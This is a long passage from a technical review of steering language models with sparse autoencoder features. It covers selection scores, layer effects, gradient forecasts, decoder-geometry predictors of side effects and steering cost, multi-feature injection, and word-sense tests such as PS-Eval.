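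To check this pattern, the researchers measured how much more often than chance the generated word and the feature's top token occur together in ordinary text. The association was stronger for features with high input scores, whatever their output scores. The researchers suggest that features with high input and output scores may therefore be less suitable for steering. The output score does not detect the problem, because "lenses" is on the contact feature's list and counts as a success.

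### What later layers do to a push

The effect of depth follows partly from the way a transformer adds up its residual stream. Let uₖ be the update that layer k adds. If a researcher adds αd after layer m, the stream at the end of the network changes by

αd + Σ (uₖ with the push − uₖ without it), summed over all layers k after m

The first term is the push itself, which stays in the stream, and the second is the combined reaction of all later layers. After an early push, many layers may amplify it, turn it into something else or cancel it. If their reactions add up to −0.8αd, for example, only a fifth of the push remains. After a push at the last layer, the second term is zero, and only the final normalisation and the output matrix act on the push before a token is chosen.

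The length of the residual stream also differs by layer, so the same coefficient is larger relative to the stream at some layers than at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length grows roughly in proportion to the layer number. Louapre's coefficient of 8.5 is more than half the stream's length at layer 15, but it would be about 170% of the length at layer 5 and only about 28% at layer 30.

The output scores support only part of this account. Late pushes usually promote the tokens that the logit lens predicts, as one would expect if few layers come between the push and the output. But the scores do not show that early pushes do little, because a push can strongly affect tokens outside the feature's list and still score low. This would probably have happened with Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature.

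Arad and colleagues did not follow a push from layer to layer, so we cannot tell from their data whether later layers amplify it or cancel it. They also did not compare layers using pushes of equal length relative to the residual stream. Scaling the push by the largest activation on the prompt may correct for some of the difference in length, but they did not test this.

### The same feature in different contexts

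Later layers react to everything in the stream, so a push along one direction can have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much these effects vary after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway through the network. They removed features instead of strengthening them. For each text in which a feature was active, they ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction of the stream, then again on the same reconstruction without the feature:

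Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Where the feature is removed, the change always lies along its decoder direction, and only the size of the change depends on the text. Any variation in the direction of Δ must therefore come from the later layers or the final normalisation. Measuring this variation tests whether later layers transform an intervention more directly than the output scores do.

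The researchers collected up to 64 of these effects per feature, scaled each to length one and examined the shape of the cluster they formed. They first averaged the cosine between every pair of effects. An average close to 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in the same direction in every text, as a steering direction should. If a feature failed this test, they checked whether its effects pointed in opposite directions along one line, formed several tight groups, or stayed within a space of a few dimensions. They classed the remaining clusters as diffuse or assigned them no shape.

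One survey compared features for concepts with features for functions. The concept features help the model recall which country a city is in. The function features are active while the model applies an operation to the contents of the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier string of random words, or applying a rule about invented terms ("Every storpist is a stopin"). The function group also includes features from a translation task, which combines an operation with stored vocabulary.

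In one task, the prompt paired sets of random words with labels, and the model had to find the right label. Removing nine function features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

The table covers features with at least eight usable effects. Matryoshka is a variant of the Top-K design.

| Features | Number | Same direction in every text | Within a few dimensions | Diffuse | No shape assigned | Other |
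|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 | 0 |
| Countries, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 | 12 |
| Countries, Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 | 11 |
| Countries, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 | 3 |

Fewer than one in 400 of the country features had a consistent direction of effect. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France may make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in another. A single direction would be surprising for function features, since copying "apple" and copying "car" raise different logits. A fixed steering vector therefore seems poorly suited to controlling an operation such as copying.

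The results for country features are weaker evidence against steering. Removal subtracts only a feature's existing activation, while steering often adds several times its maximum. An addition that large could outweigh the context and have a more uniform effect, as it does when every answer ends in the same repeated word. The study also covers only one layer, in the part of the network where Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds. Directions may be more consistent near the output, where fewer layers remain to change them.

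### How much selection by output score helps

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score identifies good steering features by steering their sampled features on 50 neutral openings and counting the listed tokens in the next 20 tokens of text. Without selection, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per text. About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01, and dropping them raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

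Some of this improvement comes from depth, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8. The output score still helped within those layers, so features need testing even when they come from a late layer.

This test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same list of tokens. *AxBench* uses a more independent test, in which a judge grades the text against a written description of the concept. The table gives the harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, out of 2.

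| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a twofold to threefold improvement by comparing their best results with the published ones. The gain over their own unselected features is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Those unselected features already scored higher than the published results, and they suggest that this difference comes from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge.

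The averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test. Selection helps when a user can choose among several features for a concept. If the only available feature has a low output score, the user can expect it to steer poorly, but the method does not improve it.

### Interpretability and a rule based on confidence

Researchers often choose features with clear descriptions, assuming these will also steer well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption by comparing whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using one middle layer per model, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

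The researchers measured interpretability by having a judge model write a description of each feature from 15 short passages, then use it to guess which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. They averaged the accuracy of these guesses over 100 features per SAE and compared it with the SAE's average *AxBench* score. The two measures ranked about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, giving a Kendall's rank coefficient of 0.298 on a scale from −1 (every pair in opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order). The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative at the two least sparse levels, but each level had only 15 SAEs.

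Wang and colleagues then proposed a new way to choose features, based on how much a push changes the model's confidence in its next token. If p is the probability of the most likely token, then

C = −log p, and ΔC = C with the push − C without it

A higher C means less confidence. If pushing one feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39, and if pushing another lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, ΔC is +1.39. The rule selects the largest changes in either direction, so it treats the two features as equally promising.

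Unlike the output score, the rule doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely. It could therefore select a feature like Louapre's, whose list of promoted tokens is misleading, but it could also select one that only makes the model less certain. In the table, both selection methods improve the average *AxBench* score in all three models.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
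|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| By output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The researchers report an average gain of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the averages in the table give gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger figure may be an average of the percentage gains of individual SAEs, so SAEs with very low scores could have a large effect on it.

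Even the smaller gains may be overestimates. For each SAE, the researchers tried subsets of several sizes, some with only one feature, and kept the subset that steered best. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the average even if the rule doesn't help. They used the same subset sizes for the output-score method, though other sizes might have suited it better.

They also report that the link between interpretability and steering performance disappears among the features that steer best (coefficient −0.069, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). But this coefficient relates an SAE's interpretability to the percentage by which selecting features improved its steering score. It does not relate the selected features' interpretability to their steering performance.

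Measuring improvement in percentages might also produce a near-zero or slightly negative result, because the more interpretable SAEs tended to steer somewhat better before selection, and the same absolute improvement is a smaller percentage of a higher starting score. To test whether the best steering features are hard to interpret, we would need an interpretability score and a steering score for each individual feature.

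### Discovery scores and measured effects

Another common way to find features is to score how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ask in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* whether such scores predict what an intervention will do. In their simple example of how the scores can fail, two parts of the model's state always have the same value on ordinary text, but only the second affects the output. The first then correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary text cannot reveal this because the two values never differ there.

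The paper proves a more general version of this point. Observations show how a model responds only along directions in which its activations naturally vary. If a push has any component outside those directions, its effect could have any size or sign and still fit the observations. The proof holds for any number of prompts, although the practical gap may look larger in this study because it analysed groups of at most 11 prompts.

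Someone with access to the model's weights can instead compute a gradient, which gives the change in an output per unit of a very small push. For an output F and a feature with decoder direction d, the predicted effect of steering is

α = average over prompts of d · ∇F

where F is the log-probability of the right answer. This takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Because the gradient passes through all the later layers, it includes their reactions to a small push, which the logit lens leaves out.

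Guo and colleagues tested the gradient on one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. For comparison, they fitted a straight line to the output against the stream's position along the feature's direction on ordinary prompts. The line's slope typically overstated the effect of small steering pushes more than 100-fold, while the gradient matched that effect almost exactly.

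The near-perfect match is unsurprising, since a gradient by definition describes the effect of a small push. Removing a feature is a harder test. Where removal had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the fitted line predicted it in 17% to 35%. The line did badly partly because it used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens. The researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

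The gradient predicts a feature's effect less reliably as the push grows. With a push scaled to the feature's maximum activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Anthropic's demonstrations often used pushes at least that strong, so for such steering a gradient can help shortlist features but cannot replace a sweep.

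Gradients also helped with choosing a feature. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, the feature with the largest gradient also had the largest steering effect when the push was scaled to the feature's maximum activation. A statistical test of feature importance identified that feature in three combinations, and the slope of the fitted line did so in one. But the feature with the largest effect on the right answer's probability is not necessarily useful, since pushing it may lower that probability or also change other parts of the output.

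### What the surveys miss

Most of these measurements test one feature at a time, so, like single-feature sweeps, they can miss functions that several features share. Removing nine function features at once ruined Gemma's performance on the labelling task, but as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that each was necessary.

The evidence also comes from few model families. Arad and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues used only Gemma 2 models, as were two of the three models in Wang and colleagues' study and two of the four in Guo and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues' main estimate for Llama comes from just 23 feature-task pairs. It is therefore uncertain whether the division between early and late layers is equally sharp in other families or in much larger models.

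Scores from a language-model judge are hard to compare between studies. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the unselected features scored 0.247 higher in Arad and colleagues' test than in the published one. That difference is about three times the gain from selecting features by output score. Measuring logits avoids this problem but does not show whether the model can still write a sensible answer. The selection scores also do not measure unrelated abilities, so a feature could have a high output score and still make the model worse at arithmetic.

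## Decoder geometry: why a push spreads, and whether the spread can be forecast

Steering a model along a feature that promotes the right words can have other effects, which depend partly on how the feature's direction overlaps with others in the SAE's decoder. Two studies from 2026 tested whether measuring this overlap before steering can predict how a feature will behave.

### How far a push moves other features

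Suppose a researcher adds αd to the stream, where d is the steered feature's decoder direction and has length one. A neighbouring feature in the same SAE reads the stream with its own encoder vector e and offset b. Its reading, before the ReLU or threshold sets low values to zero, becomes

e · (h + αd) + b = (e · h + b) + α(e · d)

If the neighbour's encoder and decoder vectors have length one and point the same way, e · d is the cosine c between the two features' directions, and the neighbour's reading changes by αc. In practice this is only approximately true, because training does not force a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to point the same way. If the neighbour's encoder vector tilts away from the steered feature's direction, its reading changes less.

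The table follows a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 that switches on when its reading reaches 10.

| Coefficient α | Shift in the reading (0.3α) | Reading if it starts at 0 | Reading if it starts at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3, off | 7, off |
| 30 | 9 | 9, off | 13, on |
| 40 | 12 | 12, on | 16, on |

Both the text and the coefficient therefore determine whether the neighbour switches on. If a feature has a negative cosine, the push lowers its reading. For example, if the cosine is −0.3 and the reading is 12, a push of 10 lowers the reading to 9 and switches the feature off.

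The number of affected features can grow much faster than the coefficient α. A feature that starts at zero and switches on at 10 needs a cosine with the steering direction of at least 10/α, which is 0.25 at α = 40 but only 0.05 at α = 200. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Only features whose directions are close to the steering direction therefore switch on at α = 40, while at α = 200 about 22 out of 32,000 randomly oriented features would also switch on by chance.

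For features at a later layer, the push first passes through everything in between. If φ(h) is a later feature's activation as a function of the stream at the steered layer, then for a small push

φ(h + αd) − φ(h) ≈ α ∇φ(h) · d

The gradient ∇φ(h) is the direction in which the later feature is most sensitive to changes in the stream. A push along d spreads widely if d overlaps with the gradients of many later features. Those gradients don't have to resemble the decoder directions near d, so crowding at the steered layer is only an indirect guide to how widely the push spreads in later layers.

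*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) offers some evidence that overlap causes the spread. In a controlled setup, reducing interference between feature directions made interventions on single features more reliable.

### Where the approximation fails

A feature that is switched off has a gradient of zero, so the gradient formula wrongly predicts that no push will switch it on. The table above avoids this problem only because it tracks the reading before the threshold is applied.

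*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes work by Lindsey in which removing a feature affected the model's performance significantly more than doubling it. Under the formula, the two effects should be equally large, because removing a feature with activation a subtracts ad from the stream and doubling it adds ad.

Models also absorb some disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space within which the output stays very similar. A push has little effect unless it crosses the edge of such a region, when the effect can be large. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests this by rotating the stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measuring the response at the second-to-last layer. The model is more sensitive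 to some directions than to others, so two features with equally crowded neighbourhoods can spread their effects differently.

Large coefficients also lengthen the residual stream vector, which adds further error to the forecast. Guo and colleagues' gradient predictions also became unreliable for strong pushes, so a forecast based on geometry should work best when steering is weak.

### Duan's forecast of stability and collateral spread

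In June 2026, Duan tested such forecasts on 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-70M, a very small research model. The Wikipedia passages used for each feature included some that activated it strongly, some that activated it weakly or not at all, and some chosen at random. Duan added the feature's decoder direction with a coefficient of α = 1 and recorded two kinds of side effect.

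Stability measures whether the push changes the logits in the same direction in every passage. If Δᵢ is the change in the logits for passage i and Δ̄ is the average change, then

stability = average over passages of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan counts these within a fixed panel of frequently active features, 1,024 of them in Llama, and divides the count by the average length of the logit change. The division stops a feature from getting a low score just because it does very little. However, the length includes unwanted logit changes, so a feature that changes the logits of thousands of irrelevant tokens also gets a lower score. The panel can also miss rare features, such as one for a single sense of a word.

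The predictors came from four sources, all available without steering:

- Decoder geometry includes crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours, and the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature fires.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features fire at the same time.
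- The direct-logit footprint describes the size and concentration of the direction's logit-lens scores, calculated without the final normalisation.

A linear model combined all the predictors except activation strength. For features it had not been fitted to, the correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of later features affected was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. Firing frequency alone gave correlations between −0.05 and 0.14. The side effects of these small pushes were therefore partly predictable.

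In a more practical test, Duan ranked unseen features by predicted cleanliness, a score that rises with stability and falls with collateral spread. Duan then steered the features with the highest and lowest predicted scores, 25 to 32 in each group, on new passages.

| Model | Layer steered, layer measured | Stability (clean, messy) | Collateral per unit of effect (clean, messy) | Significant difference |
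|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 8, 10 | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 4, 5 | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.682, 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12, 16 | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.433, 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16, 20 | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.209, 0.281 | Collateral |

Llama shows the largest relative reduction in collateral, about 26%. Multiplying the table's collateral figures by the average effect gives roughly 2.7 affected features out of 1,024 in the clean group and 3.6 in the messy group. In Pythia, the clean features moved more later features than the messy ones did (25.9 against 23.3). They look slightly better in the table only because they also changed the logits more.

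The ranking's gain over picking a feature at random, which is what a user would normally want to know, is smaller. In Gemma, randomly chosen features scored 0.434 for collateral, almost the same as the clean group, so the ranking identified some messy features but no unusually clean ones. In GPT-2, random features scored 3.83, which was not significantly different from the clean group's score. The gain in stability over random features was significant in both GPT-2 and Pythia.

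"Clean" is also a relative term. If all the logit changes have the same length, a stability of s means that the changes in two passages have an average cosine of at most s². This limit is about 0.37 for the clean features in GPT-2 but no more than 0.05 for those in Llama, so even the Llama features with the best forecasts changed the logits in almost unrelated directions from one passage to the next.

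The pushes were also far weaker than those used to change a model's writing. Judging by measurements from Louapre for Llama and from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen for Gemma, the push at α = 1 is perhaps 6% of the stream's length in Llama and nearer 0.1% in Gemma. If Gemma ran at low numerical precision, rounding errors could be comparable to the push, which might partly explain its weak results. Duan tried other strengths only in GPT-2, where the clean features stayed more stable at 0.5, 1 and 2, but their advantage in collateral was no longer significant at 2. It is unknown whether the forecasts hold at the strengths used in practice.

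### Why no single predictor carried over

In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of collateral, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the best was the direct-logit footprint, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between encoder vector length and stability (0.35).

The first-order account suggests one reason for the differences. The spread depends on the length of the push, its overlap with other directions and the response of later layers. A predictor based on one of these factors is useful only if that factor varies between features. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma SAEs, all decoder directions have the same length, so length cannot help predict which features spread more. In the Llama SAE, the lengths vary (the standard deviation is 26% of the mean), and because α was always 1, features with longer directions received larger pushes.

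In Llama, decoder length correlated with the size of the logit change (0.73) and the number of affected features (0.41). The direct-logit footprint also grows with decoder length, so some of the success in Llama came from predicting how hard each feature was pushed. That does not explain Llama's result in the screening test, where the clean and messy groups changed the logits by almost the same amount (12.82 and 12.85).

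The dictionaries also differ in average crowding, which was 0.39 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Pythia, but 0.26 in Llama and 0.18 in Gemma. Gemma's features also fired alongside far more other features. Duan suggests that such differences determine which predictor works, but four models with different SAE designs are too few to test this.

Geometry alone predicted the number of affected features with a correlation of only 0.09 in Pythia, where one layer separated the push from the measurement, and 0.54 in Llama, where four layers did. Decoder length accounts for part of the Llama correlation. These results do not fit well with the expectation that crowding matters less when more layers lie between the push and the measurement.

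A further test used the same Llama model and layers but SAEs with about 128,000 features instead of 32,000. The predictors still worked, but screening no longer reduced collateral significantly. The clean group scored 0.248 and the messy group 0.293, a difference in the same direction as before that may have missed significance because the groups were small. Ranking by the direct-logit footprint alone now selected more stable features, which it had not done significantly with the smaller SAEs. The choice of SAE thus seems to matter even when the model stays the same, and anyone using this method would have to refit it for each SAE.

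### Forecasting how hard a feature must be pushed

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked a different question about the same geometry. They wanted to predict the coefficient a feature needs, without sweeping it. They defined a feature's steering cost as the smallest tested coefficient that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points:

α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

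B(α) is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses at coefficient α. The researchers chose features that were more active on such prompts than on neutral text, kept those that measurably changed the output, and tested eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20.

Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. It is nearly the same as Duan's crowding but keeps the sign of each cosine. A negative correlation in the table means that features in denser neighbourhoods needed smaller coefficients.

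| Model and layer | Depth in the network | Features that never reached the threshold | Correlation among features that did | Correlation among all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, wider SAE | 77% | 11% | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | −0.546 | −0.523 |
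| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | 13% | about 0.01 | 0.275 |

At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, steering made so much of the output incoherent that the researchers excluded it from their main conclusions.

Density gives only a rough ranking, and a user can't choose a coefficient from it. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, nearly all of the responsive features had a cost of 2, 3 or 5, and a regression on the geometry explained almost none of the variation in cost. But the ranking needs no forward passes. With the wider SAE, it also did somewhat better than steering each feature once at a coefficient of 1 and measuring the change in refusals, a method that gave a correlation of −0.339.

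The last two columns of the table raise a problem for this explanation. If isolated features need larger coefficients, the features that never reached the threshold should be among the most isolated, and including them should leave the correlation strong. Instead, including them weakened the correlation in every Gemma case, and by more than half at layer 22. Presumably many of those features failed for some other reason, such as having little to do with refusal. In Qwen the relationship reversed, and crowded features were more likely to fail. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to BatchTopK, the method used to train the Qwen SAE, but the Llama SAE was also trained with BatchTopK and showed the usual pattern.

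The researchers conclude that the relationship weakens near the output. This holds in the larger Gemma model, but in the smaller one the relationship is stronger at layer 22 than at layer 20 before it disappears at layer 24. Side effects are also hard to compare between layers because the paper describes the size of the push in two ways. Its formula adds α times the decoder direction, but its explanation for the collapse at layer 24 treats the push as proportional to the norm of the residual stream, which was about 2.5 times as large there as at layer 22.

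All the costs depend on a classifier that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". On 160 answers that an independent judge had also labelled, it found only 57.5% of the refusals, although 97.9% of the answers it flagged were refusals. It missed refusals that didn't use a standard phrase. Khan and colleagues argue that the costs are therefore probably too high and that the true correlations are stronger. That would follow if the classifier missed refusals equally often for every feature. But if crowded features tend to produce the standard phrases and isolated ones produce milder objections, the classifier would make the crowded features' costs look lower than they are.

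### What neighbours contribute to a push

Khan and colleagues use "co-recruitment" to explain why crowded features need less force to produce refusal. Steering a crowded feature also moves its neighbours, which add to the effect if they promote refusal too. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of features that needed little force were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that needed more.

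The alignment is informative, but the mechanism is doubtful. The model receives only the vector αd and does not use the SAE, so the activations of neighbouring features add nothing to the steering effect. If a feature's neighbours point towards refusal, its own direction probably does too, and that alone could explain why a small coefficient is enough. Comparing features that are equally aligned with refusal but have different neighbours would separate these explanations.

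### Whether cheap features are less clean

Together, the two studies suggest that steering features that need smaller coefficients may often cause more side effects. In most of Khan and colleagues' tests, crowded features needed smaller coefficients, and in Duan's test of GPT-2, steering crowded features changed more features at a later layer. The trade-off is an inference, because the studies used different models and neither measured both coefficient size and side effects for the same features and behaviour. Khan and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

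The trade-off also depends on what one holds constant. Suppose a crowded feature reaches the refusal threshold at a coefficient of 2 and has neighbours with a cosine of 0.4, while an isolated feature reaches it at 5 and has neighbours with a cosine of 0.2.

| Comparison | Shift in the crowded feature's neighbours | Shift in the isolated feature's neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Both at a coefficient of 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
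| Each at the coefficient it needs | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The crowded feature disturbs its neighbours twice as much at the same coefficient, but slightly less when the effect on refusals is matched, though it may have more neighbours. The bottom row is the relevant comparison for a user who wants a given change in behaviour. Duan divides by the size of the logit change, which comes closer to that comparison than a raw count does, but a change in the logits is not the same as a change in the target behaviour.

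Some of the spread may also be harmless. If a refusal feature's neighbours are other refusal features, moving them is part of the intended effect. Crowding measures how many directions lie nearby without showing what they represent.

### Injecting many features at once

Pushing along several directions at once makes their overlaps add up. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (August 2026) tested an extreme case in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They took the stream vector at the noun in short sentences of the form "This is a shovel" and added a sum of up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions with random coefficients, after rescaling the sum to the length of the original vector. They then ran the SAE on the result and counted how many of the noun's original features were no longer active.

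In the Gemma 3 models, positive coefficients switched off a substantial share of the original features, mainly in the early and middle layers, while negative or mixed coefficients switched off few. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral-7B, positive, negative and mixed coefficients all switched off many.

After rescaling, 2,000 directions push no harder than one, so the growing losses come from the makeup of the push. When all the coefficients have the same sign, even a slight tendency for decoder directions to point the same way adds up. If their average cosine is 0.01, about 95% of the squared length of an equal sum of 2,000 directions comes from their overlaps. The combined push then lies mostly along one shared direction. Mixed signs largely cancel that shared part, which could explain why positive and mixed coefficients had such different effects in Gemma.

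SAE design may explain some of the losses in GPT-2 and Llama, for which Bolik and colleagues used Top-K-style SAEs. In a strict Top-K SAE, each newly active feature displaces another, even if the displaced feature's reading has not fallen. The Mistral SAE uses a ReLU, so the losses in Mistral need another explanation.

Combining fewer features can preserve more of their meaning. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which has a model describe the meaning of an injected direction, combines two directions at the total strength normally used for one. In selected examples, the description kept both meanings. For instance, features for enthusiasm and coffee produced "love of coffee".

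Bolik and colleagues ran the experiment to explain an effect they had seen in ordinary text. Adding a compatible adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun, even though the phrase still refers to a shovel. The losses grew towards the later layers, unlike those from injected features in Gemma, so the researchers concluded that interference may contribute but cannot fully explain the effect. If one harmless word can switch off half of a noun's features, a large collateral spread is weak evidence of damage unless the output also gets worse.

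## Word-sense tests: homonyms, related words and shared spelling

The features active on a word depend on the words around it, which is how a model can keep the meanings of a homonym apart. "Bank" should activate finance features in a sentence about loans and river features in a sentence about fishing. SAE features don't always separate the two so cleanly, and a push along a "bank" feature may then affect both meanings. This can happen in four ways:

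- The feature responds to the word itself, whatever it means.
- The feature's decoder direction is a mixture of two meanings.
- The output matrix has only one entry for the token "bank", so a push that makes the word more likely does not settle its meaning.
- The feature's label names only the commonest meaning, so the researcher does not know that the feature has others.

### How a push reaches the wrong meaning

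If a feature fires on every "bank", its decoder direction probably represents the word more than either meaning. Adding that direction may make the word more prominent without favouring money or rivers. Suppression causes a clearer problem. Setting the feature to zero changes every sentence that contains the word, so a researcher who wanted less talk of finance would also alter sentences about river banks.

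A mixed direction is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the food and web-technology meanings of "cookies" correspond to two directions of length one, at right angles, and the feature's decoder direction is

d = 0.8 · food + 0.6 · web

This direction also has length one. A push of 10 along it adds 8 units of food and 6 of web technology, although a researcher who trusted the label "baked cookies" would expect 10 and 0. Ordinary SAE training can produce such a mixture. If one feature fires equally strongly on both meanings and no other feature helps to separate them, the direction that minimises the reconstruction error is proportional to the average of the two meanings' directions, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. The 8 and 6 would result if about 57% of the uses of "cookies" in the training text referred to food. Spillover between overlapping directions adds a further side effect,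 even for a feature with a single meaning.

The shared output token can also cause leakage even when the feature itself is clean. If w is the output matrix's entry for "bank", a push changes that token's logit by roughly α(d · w), whichever meaning the context calls for. Suppose a finance feature promotes "bank" and the text so far is "They pulled the boat up onto the". The push makes "bank" more likely here too, and a reader will take it to mean the riverside. The next words depend on both the boat and the continuing push, so the model might go on to write about reeds or a loan. The output score that Arad and colleagues use can't be used to distinguish the two meanings.

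An incomplete label hides leakage rather than causing it, since a rare meaning may not appear in the passages the label is based on. *Steering LLMs?* cites earlier work in which the apparent meaning of a neuron varied with the dataset researchers used to study it.

Reading left to right also limits how well any feature can separate meanings. *Steering LLMs?* gives the examples "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". When a left-to-right model reaches "bar" in either sentence, it has read only "The bar", so its activations at that point are identical and the same features fire.

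### Features that ignore meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 words with at least two distinct meanings in nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They first compared neuron activations between pairs of sentences. The two target words could be the same or different, and so could their meanings, which gave four kinds of pair. From the average similarity of each kind they calculated

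R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

R is positive if sharing a word makes the activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. It was positive at every layer tested. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last, so the influence of the word itself weakened with depth but did not disappear. The measure may overstate this influence somewhat, because synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing.

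They then tested public SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They counted a feature as active on a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either meaning. They called it sense-blind if it fired for both meanings and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation.

| Layer | Active features per word (32,000-feature SAE) | Sense-blind share (32,000 features) | Sense-blind share (128,000 features) |
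|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In the smaller SAE, 18% to 32% of the active features did not depend on meaning. Quadrupling the dictionary size made little difference, though the share rose slightly at four of the five layers. In SAEs for Pythia-410M, the share was 19% to 36%.

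These shares are rough because, with about ten sentences per meaning, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, nearly as large as the cutoff. So a feature that ignores meaning could easily fail the test, and one that moderately separates the meanings could pass it.

The test also flags features that do not represent a particular word. The researchers' main example is feature 5132 at layer 8, which was sense-blind for 232 polysemous words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". They conclude that it encodes the form of words, but a feature for the form of "church" should not fire on "dance", and this one fires on 47.5% of all inputs. It seems more likely to represent something general that many sentences share. Its automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", doesn't describe it well either. So the share of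 features tied to a specific word may be much lower than the share that is sense-blind.

Some of the failure to distinguish word senses is unavoidable because Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the word itself, before GPT-2 had processed any later clues. BERT doesn't have this limit because it uses context on both sides of a word. Its R fell to 0.21, lower than GPT-2's minimum but still clearly above zero, so missing context can explain only part of the failure.

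### PS-Eval: one word in two sentences

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a test called PS-Eval from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as with "space" in an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half, the meanings differ, as when one sentence is about an open space and the other is about astronauts walking in outer space. For each sentence, the researchers find the SAE feature that activates most strongly on the word. Ideally, the top feature would be the same when the meanings match and different when they do not.

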